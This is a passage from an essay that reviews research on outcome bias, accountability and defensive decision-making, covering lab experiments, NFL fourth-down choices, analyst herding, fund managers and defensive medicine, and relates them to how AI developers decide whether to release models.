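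Participants rated physicians and patients about equally after a success, but rated physicians lower after a failure. They may judge people more harshly for risking someone else's life, and anyone who releases a dangerous AI model takes that kind of risk.

Even after a failure, the average rating stayed slightly above zero, so the bad result removed most of the praise but did not lead people to condemn the decision in general. Neither study included a group that heard no result, so it is impossible to tell how much failure lowered the ratings and how much success raised them. The difference matters because it determines whether judging by results encourages or discourages the operation. A physician who operates has a 92% chance of a rating of 1.81 and an 8% chance of 0.45, an average of 1.70. If people who had heard no result would have rated the decision below 1.70, judging by results makes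 operating more attractive to the physician. Serious harm from a release is also improbable in most cases, so AI developers might usually receive undeserved credit for taking risks and only occasionally undeserved blame.

Only 44 participants said results should not count, and their ratings still differed by 0.64 on the standardised scale. Most of the others thought results should count, unlike the students in 1988. Aiyer and colleagues asked this question after participants rated the decision, so some may have been justifying the rating they had already given. But if many people judge by results on principle, telling them about outcome bias will not change their minds.

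### Hindsight and inaction

Baron and Hershey told their subjects the probability of each result. In real disputes, people have to estimate the probabilities afterwards, which allows a second error, hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it seemed to people who did not know it. In the second case of the earlier worked example, release was not negligent by Judge Hand's test, because the expected harm was 2 and holding the model back would have cost 5. A jury that has seen the harm and thinks its chance was 4% instead of 1% would put the expected harm at 8 and find the release negligent.

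People also tend to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm allowed by doing nothing, which is called omission bias. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found in 1990 that many people would refuse a vaccine that might kill a child, even if the disease would kill more children. Releasing a model is an act, so omission bias makes it easier to defend holding the model back. But stopping a training run is also an act, so in that case the bias would favour letting the run continue.

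Similarly, people regret a bad result more after acting than after doing nothing, a finding that *What is normal?* (Feldman, 2019) describes as widely replicated.

An earlier bad result can reverse this, as Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) found in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*. They asked 165 Dutch students about two football coaches. One fields three new players for the next match, the other keeps the same team, and both lose 3–0. When the students knew nothing about the previous match, 41 of 55 thought the coach who had changed the team would feel more regret. When both teams had also lost the previous match, 37 of 55 thought the coach who had kept the same team would. In a second experiment, 75 students rated each coach's responsibility for the defeat from 1 to 7.

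| Previous match | Coach who changed the team | Coach who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| No information | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Lost | 3.2 | 5.2 |

The students gave credit for making a change, even though the change achieved nothing in these scenarios. If people judge AI developers the same way, an incident makes it harder to defend carrying on as before. For a company that regularly releases models, holding the next one back would be like changing the team, so caution would become easier to defend. But if the company has been withholding a model and attackers exploit a security flaw that the model could have found, continuing to withhold it would be like fielding the losing team again, and the company could be blamed for its caution.

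The earlier result also has to be informative. When the first defeat was against a much stronger professional team, the students split almost evenly over which coach was more responsible. Likewise, an incident at a rival with a very different product might do little to change what people expect of a developer.

Critics blame intelligence agencies for both false alarms and missed threats. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) call this "accountability ping-pong" in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*. An agency that has just missed a threat has a reason to raise more alarms, at least until a false alarm causes a scandal.

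### Answering for the process or the result

If people judge results unfairly, an obvious remedy is to judge how the decision was made. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when having to justify oneself improves judgment. In an interview with Beck (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that it helps if people expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and if they are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. People who know what the audience wants may move towards it, sometimes without noticing, as might a safety evaluator who knows that the chief executive wants to launch next week.

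In many laboratory experiments, people have done better when held accountable for their process rather than their results. In a 1996 study, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked people to estimate other people's attitudes. Those who had to explain how they reached their answers gave better-calibrated estimates than those held accountable only for accuracy. (Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, things people call 70% likely are true about 70% of the time.) *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists other benefits, including more thorough searches for information and less tendency to keep funding a failing project because of the money already spent on it. That last benefit could help a developer deciding whether to abandon an expensive training run.

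Supporters of process-based accountability argue that people can control how they decide but not their luck, and that fear of a bad result makes their thinking rigid. A demand for good results also gives no guidance on how to get them. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared such a demand to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

The advantage is not universal. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found it in relatively simple tasks, but not in complex ones where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit. Patil and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who had to justify their procedures fell for the decoy effect, in which an inferior alternative draws people towards a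 similar but better option. The decoy makes that option easier to justify without improving it.

Patil and colleagues doubt that the favourable results apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, the people answering for their process did not know what their judges considered a good process, so they had to think broadly enough to satisfy anyone. Employees usually do know, from manuals, templates and established practice, and the safest way to satisfy a reviewer is to follow these. The two groups may also have felt that the experimenters treated them differently. Those answering for their process typically expected an interview about their thinking, which suggests respect, while some of those answering for results were only offered money.

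Process-based accountability can encourage conformity. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish between following rules too closely and straying too far from them. Summarizing this research in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) explain that people held accountable for following clear guidelines tend to fall back on standard practice, because after a failure they can say they did everything expected of them. The economic models suggested that people would copy others less if employers could see the evidence behind a decision, but this works only if employers can assess that evidence themselves. If they only check it against a list, employees will copy the usual procedure instead of the usual decision.

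Different reviewers may also expect different procedures. *Do the Right Thing* describes how research staff at an advertising agency tend to favour the analytical style of their supervisors, while creative staff tend to favour empathy and personal judgment. When managers have to justify themselves, they may favour their own group's way of deciding even more strongly, which makes agreement harder. The safety and product teams of an AI developer could easily have the same problem.

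### A ten-month forecasting contest

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Chang and colleagues ran one from August 2014 to June 2015, in which 1,850 people forecast political and economic events. One of the 137 questions was whether the World Health Organization would report a case of Ebola in a European Union country before June 2015. Everyone took a 90-minute forecasting course, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts, the process they used to make them, or an equal mixture of both.

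Half of each process score was based on habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as how often people updated their forecasts. For the other half, fellow forecasters rated how useful each written explanation was and how well it applied the training. Accuracy scores ran from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible).

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts in each group and scored the averages, with lower scores being better. The group held accountable for accuracy scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. On a yes-or-no question, this is like giving the right answer a probability of 63%, 61% and 59%. The accuracy group's lead over the process group grew during the contest. Among individual forecasters the difference was smaller, and on one of the two measures it was too small to distinguish from chance. The process group wrote more persuasive explanations,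 which led readers to revise their forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group and 9.9% for the mixed group. The mixed group was therefore close to the best group in both accuracy and persuasiveness.

A separate group that was not held accountable did much worse, at 0.41. This comparison is weaker because Chang and colleagues did not assign people to that group at random, and its members received neither training nor feedback. They also acknowledge that better guidelines might have helped the process group.

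Forecasters answered many questions, and each had a clear answer within months, so luck largely averaged out. AI developers make far fewer major releases, and serious harm is rare. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of visible disaster at a careful developer and a 4% chance at a reckless one. After 20 releases, the careful developer has an 82% chance of a clean record, but the reckless one still has a 44% chance. It would take a very long time to tell them apart by their results.

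The scoring in the contest was also fairer than ordinary blame. A forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance lost fewer points when it happened than one who had ruled it out, whereas a chief executive who correctly estimated a 1% risk may get no credit for the estimate after a disaster. Tetlock and Mellers want intelligence agencies to measure accuracy in a way that separates probability estimates from value judgments. A developer could do something similar by asking its evaluators to forecast many small events, such as whether outsiders will defeat a particular safeguard within a month. The evaluators would build a record of accuracy without waiting for a disaster, and executives would still decide which risks were worth taking.

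### Strangers, students and small stakes

Outcome bias might be weaker inside a company than in these experiments. Most of the participants were students or online volunteers who read a few lines about a stranger, and many of the cases were imaginary. An employer may have years of evidence about an employee and can ask them to explain a decision. Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias, and an experiment in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions reduced it.

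But people who judge decisions outside experiments may also be angry or have a reputation to protect, and nobody can give them the exact probabilities that Baron and Hershey's students had. Aiyer and colleagues also cite research on investments in which results affected people's trust in financial agents even though the results were due to chance alone. Basketball coaches change their strategy after narrow defeats that give them very little information.

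The effect of accountability is even harder to predict. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017) reports that accountability generally did not improve judgment on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. Deciding whether to release a powerful AI model is often politically charged, with an outcome that depends heavily on chance.

The outcome-bias studies measure how people judge a decision someone else made, while the forecasting contest measures how accurately people predict events. Neither gives participants a choice between the option they think is best and one that would be easier to defend if it failed. To test for defensive decisions, an experimenter would have to record which option participants privately thought was better, then see whether they still chose it when their pay or job depended on a judge who would know the result.

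## Evidence from sports coaches

Coaches in American football often have to choose between a play that gives their team a better chance of winning and one that is easier to justify if the team loses. Researchers can estimate which play is more likely to lead to a win from records of thousands of similar plays. Coaches also have good reason to worry about blame, because millions of people watch their decisions. When the economist David Romer studied the National Football League (NFL), the main professional league, its head coaches earned about $3 million a year, and more than a fifth lost or left their jobs each year.

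### The fourth-down decision

The attacking team tries to move the ball to the far end of a 100-yard field. It gets four plays, called downs, to advance 10 yards, and earns another four if it succeeds. On fourth down it has one play left, and the coach has three options.

The team can "go for it", using an ordinary play to try to gain the remaining yards. If it falls short, the opponent takes over the ball where the play ended. The team can also punt, kicking the ball away so that the opponent usually starts nearly 40 yards further back. If the team is close enough to the opponent's goal posts, it can attempt a field goal, which scores 3 points if the kick goes between them. A touchdown, scored by getting the ball over the opponent's goal line, is worth 6 points plus an extra kick that almost always adds a seventh.

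Football coaches have conventionally kicked on fourth down. Few people blame a defeat on a punt, but when a team goes for it and fails, everyone watching sees the coach's decision go wrong. In December 2007, Brian Billick's Baltimore Ravens were playing a team that had lost all 13 of its games. They trailed by three points with seconds left and faced fourth down near the goal line. Billick chose a field goal to tie the game, and the Ravens lost in overtime. Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction* reports that when Billick was asked why he had not gone for the win, he said of a failed attempt, "I can imagine what the critique would have been". The Ravens still fired him later that month.

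### Putting a value on each choice

*Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer 2005) used play-by-play records of 732 NFL games from 1998 to 2000 to compare kicking with going for it. The comparison depends on how much it is worth to have the ball at each point on the field. Romer measured this as the number of points by which an average team with the ball there would go on to outscore an equally good opponent.

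That number equals the points the team scores before the next first down or kickoff, plus the value of the new situation, which counts as negative if the opponent then has the ball. Each value therefore depends on the others, so Romer estimated all 101 together. One way to do this is to start by assuming that every situation is worth zero, calculate each one's average value from the points scored and the value of the next situation, and repeat with the new values until they stop changing.

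Having the ball 1 yard from its own goal line turned out to be worth −1.6 points to a team. The value reaches zero about 15 yards from that line and then rises by a point for roughly every 18 yards. After scoring, a team has to kick the ball to its opponent, which is worth −0.6 points to the scoring team on average. A field goal is therefore worth 2.4 points and a touchdown about 6.4.

Romer used only the first quarter of each game, because later on the score and the clock change what a team needs. He estimated the value of kicking using 2,560 actual kicks. Teams went for it on fourth down too rarely for him to value those attempts the same way, so he took 4,733 third-down plays and calculated what their results would have been worth on fourth down. As a check, he examined 1,338 actual fourth-down attempts from all four quarters, and their average results matched his predictions from the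 third-down plays almost exactly.

Suppose a team has fourth down 2 yards from the goal line, early in the game. A field goal is nearly certain and is worth 2.4 points, while a touchdown is worth 6.4. If the team tries for a touchdown and fails, the opponent gets the ball 2 yards from its own goal line, a position so poor that it is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. If *p* is the chance of a touchdown, the two choices are equally good when 6.4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) = 2.4, which gives a break-even chance of 18%. Teams score from there about 45% of the time, so trying for a touchdown is worth 0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5 = 3.7 points, 1.3 more than the field goal. Romer estimates that each point adds about 2.3 percentage points to the chance of winning, so trying for the touchdown adds about 3 percentage points.

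| Fourth-down situation | Success rate needed | Actual success rate | Added chance of winning | What teams did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yards from the goal line | 18% | 45% | 3 points | Kicked all nine times |
| 1 yard from the goal line | 16% | 62% | 5 points | Kicked about half the time |
| 1 yard to gain, 35 to 40 yards from the goal line | 39% | 64% | 2.5 points | Kicked about half the time |

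Across all field positions, Romer found 1,068 fourth downs on which going for it was better on average, and teams kicked on 959 of them. On the 1,604 where kicking was better, they went for it only nine times. Nearly all the apparent mistakes were therefore too cautious. A team that corrected them would win only about one more game every three seasons.

In their own half of the field, teams went for it on only 7 of the 512 fourth downs where Romer's estimates favoured it. Coaches know things about their players, the opponent and the weather that Romer's averages leave out, but this would justify so few attempts only if coaches knew their chances were well below average nearly every time. In that case, the few attempts they did make should have gone much better than average, and they did not.

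Ordinary dislike of risk cannot explain the caution either. A game ends in a win or a loss, so even a coach who dreads losing should pick the option with the best chance of winning. Either the coaches misjudged the odds, or someone (the coaches, their employers or the fans) cared about something besides the final result.

In the last row of the table, a punt leaves the team with a 51% chance of winning. Going for it raises this to 57% if it works and lowers it to 47% if it fails, for an average of about 53%. Romer calculated that a coach who prefers the punt must give a fall in the chance of winning about three times as much weight as a rise. That seems like a strong dislike of risk, but blame could make coaches cautious without it. If a coach cares only about how people react to the play itself, and nobody criticises punts, then with a 64% chance of success the coach will punt if a failure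 harms their reputation more than 0.64 ÷ 0.36 = 1.8 times as much as a success helps it. Two yards from the goal line, where attempts fail more often than they succeed, the same coach will kick even if a success helps their reputation as much as a failure harms it.

### How sure analysts can be

Later studies agree that NFL coaches were too cautious. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023), a review of the field, calls the consensus about past decisions nearly universal. It is less clear how much the caution hurt their teams.

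Derek Yam and Michael Lopez estimated how many more games a football team would win if it went for it more often on fourth down instead of kicking. They used 17 facts about each play, such as the score, the time left and the position on the field, to calculate how likely a team was to go for it. They then compared teams that kicked with similar teams that went for it, and concluded that a bolder approach would be worth about 0.4 wins a season.

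In *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior* (2019), Lopez identified a flaw in this comparison. Official records round the distance a team needs, so "fourth and 1" covers anything under 2 yards. Data from electronic chips in the ball and the players' shoulder pads showed that teams that went for it on fourth and 1 typically needed 0.70 yards, while teams that kicked needed 0.98. Attempts from a few inches away succeeded about 79% of the time, compared with 55% at the long end of the same category, so the coaches who kicked had faced a harder task than the analysts realised. For the 2017 to 2019 seasons, the original method gave an estimate of 0.35 wins lost to caution per season, which fell to 0.22 when Lopez used exact distances.

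Matching on recorded facts may even have made the problem worse. If two teams seem equally likely to go for it based on those facts and only one does, a difference in the unrecorded distance is a likely reason. Romer's method is less vulnerable to this problem because almost every team runs an ordinary play on third down, whether the distance is short or long.

Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023) raise a different objection in *Analytics, have some humility*. Modern analysts use only a few thousand games to estimate how each option affects the chance of winning, rather than points. All the plays in a game share one result, so the plays hold much less information than their huge number suggests. To measure the uncertainty, Brill and colleagues drew 101 new samples from past games, fitted a model to each and counted how many models agreed on the best choice.

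In one example, the New England Patriots were 4 points behind, 17 yards from the goal line, and needed 3 yards for a first down. A popular public model gave going for it an advantage of 3.6 percentage points over kicking a field goal and classed this as a strong recommendation. Brill and colleagues estimated an advantage of 1.1 points, and 44% of their models favoured the field goal. A critic who blamed the coach for kicking would have been relying largely on noise.

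At least 83% of the researchers' models agreed on the best decision for only 48% of all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022. In those clear cases, coaches chose correctly on 91% of the plays where they should have kicked, but on only 49% of those where they should have gone for it. Uncertainty therefore excuses many individual decisions, but it doesn't explain why the clear mistakes were so heavily skewed towards kicking.

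Coaches might also worry that opponents would adapt. Aaron Schatz, who ran the website Football Outsiders, told Scientific American that going for it more often would change how teams defended and so alter the success rate. But Brill and colleagues report that the success rate did not fall as teams went for it more often in later years.

### Fear, habit or error

Coaches may kick too often for reasons other than fear of blame. Romer suggests that they may want to maximise their chance of winning but rely on experience and intuition, which are poor guides to probabilities. Failed attempts may also stick in their minds. *Footballonomics* (2016) suggests that coaches may keep making the usual choice out of habit, and that public scrutiny may discourage them from making a better one when the reasons for it are complicated.

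Romer thinks reputational herding could make coaches more cautious, because those who depart from standard practice may lose more from failure than they gain from success. He says herding cannot explain why standard practice was cautious in the first place. Offenses used to be weaker, so the practice may date from a time when kicking was right more often. Romer doubts that this is enough, because researchers had already found too much kicking in the 1970s and coaches would have had to adapt extremely slowly. But herding would slow adaptation, so the two explanations together may account for the caution better than either alone.

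In *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to infer coaches' attitudes to risk from their decisions between 2014 and 2022. They assumed that each decision was the best possible one for someone with a certain attitude to risk, and looked for the attitude that fitted best. A cautious coach, for instance, might compare the options by how well they turn out when things go badly and ignore the average. With 4 yards to gain, 38 yards from the goal line, a coach who looks only at bad outcomes will punt, one who is a little more hopeful will try a field goal, and an optimist will go for it.

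Sandholtz and colleagues found that coaches generally behaved as if they were focusing on the worse outcomes, especially in their own half of the field, where they also behaved much more alike. But in the opponent's half, when their team had less than a 5% chance of winning, they took about as much risk as a public model recommended. Fear of blame could explain the difference, because a failed gamble does little harm to the reputation of a coach who is likely to lose anyway. But even coaches with no fear of blame might behave this way, if the need to gamble is easier to see when a team is desperate.

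Sandholtz said in BYU News' *Risk it or kick it?* that coaches think about their reputation and how owners, managers and fans see them. The calculations cannot confirm this because they treat every decision as a deliberate choice, so a coach who has misjudged the odds looks the same as one who is protecting a job.

### Coaches who may lose their jobs

The most direct evidence on career concerns comes from college football. *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list* (Owens and Roach, 2018) used information available before each season to predict whether a head coach would be fired or promoted after it. Coaches who were more likely to be fired tried for a first down on fourth down, rather than kicking, less often, while those more likely to be promoted did so more often. As a result, the less secure coaches made more decisions that lowered their chances of winning.

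This pattern matches the prediction that insecure people conform more. Habit and poor arithmetic do not easily explain it, because they should affect secure and insecure coaches alike. The economic models also suggested that people about to be dismissed would gamble, but the coaches in greatest danger generally did not. Perhaps few coaches are sure enough of dismissal before a season starts to feel they have nothing to lose. Coaches expecting promotion were bolder, which fits Holmstrom's point that people take more risk when the rewards for a better reputation rise steeply.

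Insecure coaches may instead go for it less often because they tend to have weaker teams, which are less likely to succeed. Owens and Roach adjusted for other relevant data, but Lopez's finding about exact distances shows that such adjustments can miss differences that weren't recorded. Bold coaches may also win more and become candidates for promotion as a result. Still, this is the only fourth-down study described here that compares coaches by how much they had to fear.

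The same researchers also found, in *Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance* (Roach and Owens, 2024), that NFL coaches react more strongly to earlier failures on fourth down than to earlier successes, and make worse decisions later in the game as a result. The effect came mostly from coaches with an offensive background, who may be more involved in planning these plays and more accountable for them. This hints that blame plays a part, since a second failure would look worse than the first, but Roach and Owens favour the explanation that a recent failure is easy to remember. There is little sign that failures make the next attempt less likely to work. Romer checked what happened after 636 very bad plays of various kinds and found no lasting loss of momentum.

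### Changing a team that nearly won

Coaches stick too closely to the usual choice on fourth down, but they change strategy too readily after a narrow defeat. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) found that professional football coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a narrow loss than after a narrow win. A team that loses by one point has usually played about as well as one that wins by one point, so the result is almost no evidence of whether the coach's strategy was sound.

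The published version of the study found the same among basketball coaches, even when their team had been expected to lose or had lost for reasons outside its control. Across more than 20,000 National Basketball Association games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a narrow loss, according to *The Blame Game*, by Price and colleagues in Behavioral Scientist. Meier, Flepp and Franck later confirmed the pattern in *Replication*. The hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season, according to BYU News' *moral victories might spare you losing again*.

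Coaches therefore show outcome bias even when they judge their own decisions, unless they are changing the line-up to satisfy someone else, such as the team's owner. The Dutch students in the earlier experiment thought a football coach who kept a losing team unchanged was more responsible for the next defeat. An owner who thinks the same way gives a coach a reason to change the line-up even if the change won't help. We cannot tell from these studies whether coaches are biased themselves or responding to this pressure. The changes after expected losses slightly favour the coaches' own bias, because an owner who expected the defeat has less reason to demand a response.

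### Why coaches became bolder

In 2002, when Romer's study first appeared, teams went for it on about 14% of fourth downs. The rate stayed there until 2006 and reached 17% in 2007, according to figures in *Scientific American*. In 2013 *The New York Times* launched its 4th Down Bot, a program that compared coaches' decisions with statistical recommendations, and the two differed widely.

The change became obvious around 2018. That February the Philadelphia Eagles, whose coach Doug Pederson was known for going for it, won the Super Bowl, the championship game, in a game where they scored a touchdown on fourth down. In 2019 teams went for it on 26.2% of fourth downs with 5 yards or fewer to gain, the highest rate in at least two decades, according to the NFL's *Going for it on Fourth Down Becoming the New Norm* (2020). This figure excludes the most critical plays and all longer distances, so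 it can't be compared with the earlier ones. Sandholtz and colleagues found that coaches' tolerance of risk rose between 2014 and 2022 whether their team was winning or losing, and rose more in the opponent's half than in their own.

Some coaches now treat going for it on fourth down as normal. In January 2024 Dan Campbell's Detroit Lions missed the Super Bowl after failing on two fourth downs when they could have tried field goals. Many people criticised Campbell, but he kept his job and didn't change his approach. In October 2026 he went for it only 24 yards from his own goal line, late in a game against the Green Bay Packers. Ben Johnson of the Chicago Bears was going for it even more often than Campbell, Smith (2026) reported in *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more*. Two weeks later, Smith's *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches*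 (2026) counted the Lions' and Patriots' coaches as the most aggressive.

One explanation is that public statistics lowered the blame for failing and raised the blame for playing safe, in the terms of the earlier worked example. A coach whose fourth-down attempt fails can now point to a published number that supported it, and one who kicks when the numbers favor going for it may have to explain why. Ben Baldwin, the analyst behind the model in the Patriots example, has used an automated account to post more than 11,000 fourth-down recommendations online.

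The timing gives this idea some support. Researchers argued for going for it on fourth down in 1978, and Romer did so again in 2002, but the number of attempts barely changed for years afterwards. It rose once fans and journalists could check individual decisions during a game. However, teams also came to use much more statistical analysis over the same period, so coaches may simply have changed their minds.

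Romer proposed a test of whether coaches kicked because of what they valued or because they were making a mistake. Better data and analysis would gradually correct a mistake, but would not change behaviour that reflected what coaches valued. By this test, the rise in attempts points to a mistake. But the test assumes that coaches' motives stay fixed, and the blame they expect depends on what other people believe. If owners and fans learn that going for it is often right, a coach who cares only about avoiding blame will also go for it more often.

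Comparing coaches by job security would be a better test. If coaches merely learned the odds, secure and insecure ones should have become bolder to a similar extent. If they gained protection from blame, those closest to dismissal should have changed most, and the gap that Owens and Roach found should have narrowed. Repeating their analysis on recent seasons would also help to show whether insecure coaches kick out of caution or conformity. Kicking was both cautious and conventional when nearly everyone did it, but it is only cautious where going for it has become normal.

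Public statistics can also create a new distortion. Brill and colleagues argue that analysts should not penalise coaches for ignoring a recommendation that rests on weak evidence. If analysts do penalise them, a coach with good private reasons to kick may go for it defensively, to avoid criticism.

### From coaches to AI developers

Football coaches kept making a measurable mistake for decades, despite high pay, fierce competition for their jobs and published research showing how to do better. The people who run AI developers are also well paid and work in a very competitive industry, but neither fact is a reason to assume their decisions are free of such distortions. The college results also suggest that people may make the same decision differently depending on how secure they feel. A safety evaluator who expects to lose their job might hesitate to recommend anything unusual, whether a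 delay or a release.

Evidence from football cannot show whether blame pushes AI developers toward caution or toward risk, because the conventional choice on fourth down used to be the cautious one, whereas the conventional choice among AI developers may be to release.

Coaches also get much better feedback than AI developers. They make several fourth-down decisions in most games, see each result within seconds and agree that the aim is to win. An AI developer makes only a few major releases a year, harm may take months to appear, and people inside the same company may disagree about how much safety is worth. If coaches needed decades to correct their mistake under these conditions, developers could take longer.

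A coach can defend an unusual decision with a success rate based on thousands of plays, but no comparable figure exists for the chance that criminals will misuse a new AI model. An executive who has to defend a release decision may therefore rely more on what rivals have done. A safety evaluation could help if outsiders trusted it, but they might also treat a rough estimate as a firm one, as with the fourth-down models.

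The stakes differ too. A wrong fourth-down call lowers a team's chance of winning one game by a few percentage points, so a coach who puts their reputation first risks far less harm than someone who does the same while believing a release could kill people. A bad call also hurts mainly the coach's own employer, while a harmful AI model may hurt people with no connection to the company that made it. So a developer might release models too readily from society's point of view even if everyone there did what was best for the company.

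Outsiders will find it much harder to identify defensive decisions at AI developers than in football. Brill and colleagues had records of 229,635 first-down plays and were still unsure about half of coaches' fourth-down decisions. Lopez found that about a quarter of a yard that the official records left out accounted for roughly 40% of the apparent benefit of going for it. A developer's unpublished test results could easily matter as much to whether a release looks reasonable.

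## Evidence from finance, medicine and aviation

The work of stock analysts, fund managers and doctors is closer to an AI developer's than a football coach's is, because it involves interpreting incomplete evidence and sometimes waiting months to find out who was right. Medicine and aviation also have rules that protect some people from punishment but not others, so researchers can see what happens when the threat of blame changes.

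### Analysts and fund managers

Stock analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' profits. Anyone can compare a forecast with the consensus, which is the average of the analysts' forecasts, and later with the profit the company reports. Researchers can therefore tell an unconventional forecast from a wrong one.

In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. Inexperienced analysts were also more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even when the study controlled for accuracy.

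In an earlier draft under the same title, Kubik, Solomon and Hong (1999) found that older analysts tended to publish their forecasts before younger ones and to depart further from the consensus. These results match the herding models' predictions that insecure people copy more and that following is safer than going first. Clement and Tse (2005) similarly found, in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, that analysts with more experience and a better record made bold forecasts more often.

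But experienced analysts may simply know more, which would give them better reason than beginners to depart from the consensus even if nobody worried about their job. Liyue Yan's *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* addresses this by comparing analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. The award immediately raises the winners' reputation but does not make them better forecasters. Yan measured how much each group's herding changed and subtracted one change from the other, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all analysts at the time, such as a calm market. The results fit Yan's prediction that people copy less once their reputation is high. However, an award may bring other advantages, such as better access to company executives. And since runners-up are already near the top of their profession, the comparison provides little evidence about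 people with poor reputations.

People who are already behind may gamble, as the models predicted. Yin and Zhang's *Tournaments of Financial Analysts* treats analysts as competing for a place on an annual "All-star" list and for rank within their own firm. Between 1991 and 2007, analysts who were behind partway through a contest were more likely than the leaders to make bolder forecasts for the rest of it, especially if they were inexperienced or had little time left. So inexperienced analysts seem to conform on average but gamble when they are losing.

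It is less clear that conformity makes forecasts worse. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average give their private information too much weight, which is the opposite of herding. If beginners start out overconfident, fear for their jobs might bring their forecasts closer to what the evidence supports. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that analysts herd strongly after moving to a new employer, with no significant overall effect on their accuracy.

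Employers also care whether an analyst is more or less optimistic than the consensus. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that, among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to make a favourable career move. When the analyst's own firm was helping to sell a company's shares, careers depended more on optimism and less on accuracy. The firm earns fees from such companies, so a gloomy forecast can lose it business. AI developers earn money from releases, so they might reward evaluators for unusually reassuring reports and punish them for unusually worrying ones. That would push evaluators towards release even if the convention among rivals was to wait.

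The clearest figures come from fund managers. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 people who had sole charge of an American share fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted managers as "terminated" if they left the fund and either disappeared from the industry's records or ended up managing less money. This happened to 15.5% of them in an average year, though some may have left by choice. If a fund did 10 percentage points worse than its exposure to the market would predict, its manager became about 7 points more likely to be terminated at age 44, the average, and 14 points more likely at age 34.

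Among managers under 45, each percentage point of underperformance raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 points, while each point of outperformance lowered it by only 0.3. Suppose such a manager considers a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose 5 points. Losing would raise the chance of termination by 8.6 points and winning would lower it by 1.6, so the bet would raise it by 3.5 points on average. The manager therefore has good reason to refuse the bet, even though investors have no expected loss from it.

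Chevalier and Ellison also asked whether firms punished managers for being different, separately from how well they performed. The table shows how many percentage points higher a manager's chance of termination was if they were one standard deviation bolder than average, either in their choice of industries or in how much risk they took.

| Manager | Unusual mix of industries | Unusual level of risk |
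|---|---|---|
| Age 35, fund did badly | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| Age 35, fund did well | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Age 45, fund did badly | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| Age 45, fund did well | +0.4 | −2.2 |

Only three of these figures (4.5, 5.5 and 2.7) are large enough to distinguish from chance, and all three concern funds that did badly. Still, there is no sign that young managers gained any job security by succeeding unconventionally. Consistent with these incentives, a manager ten years younger than average kept 11 or 12% closer to the typical fund on each of three measures of boldness. This contradicts Prendergast and Stole's model, which predicts that new managers will be too bold. Chevalier and Ellison suggest that the model fits poorly because young fund managers do not yet know how able they are.

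The age gap may partly come from who stays in the job. If firms dismiss bold managers who fail, the bold managers who reach 50 are the ones who succeeded. Chevalier and Ellison also did not test whether conventional portfolios were worse for investors. Other research had found little sign that some funds consistently beat others. If so, copying the typical fund would cost investors very little.

Fund companies also have a legitimate reason to dislike surprises, because they sell each fund as following a certain style. Jeff Vinik ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, which beat 80% of growth funds in 1995. He left in 1996 after the press criticised his heavy investment in technology shares and then his move into cash and bonds. The New York Times wrote that the trouble was "not his underperformance, but how he did it".

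A company may dismiss someone even if it thinks they were only unlucky. Investors withdraw money from funds that do badly, and Chevalier and Ellison found weak evidence that replacing the manager cut these withdrawals by about half. The board of an AI developer could have the same reason to dismiss an executive it doesn't blame for an accident, if customers and politicians judge by results.

### Patients who cannot sue

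Doctors practise defensive medicine when they depart from normal care to reduce their legal risk. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* distinguishes two forms: assurance practices, in which doctors investigate low-risk patients more than necessary, and avoidance practices, in which they try not to treat high-risk patients.

The effect of malpractice liability on doctors' decisions is difficult to measure because almost every patient can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found an exception in the US military's health system, where some patients could not sue.

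| | At a military hospital | At a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty member of the armed forces | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

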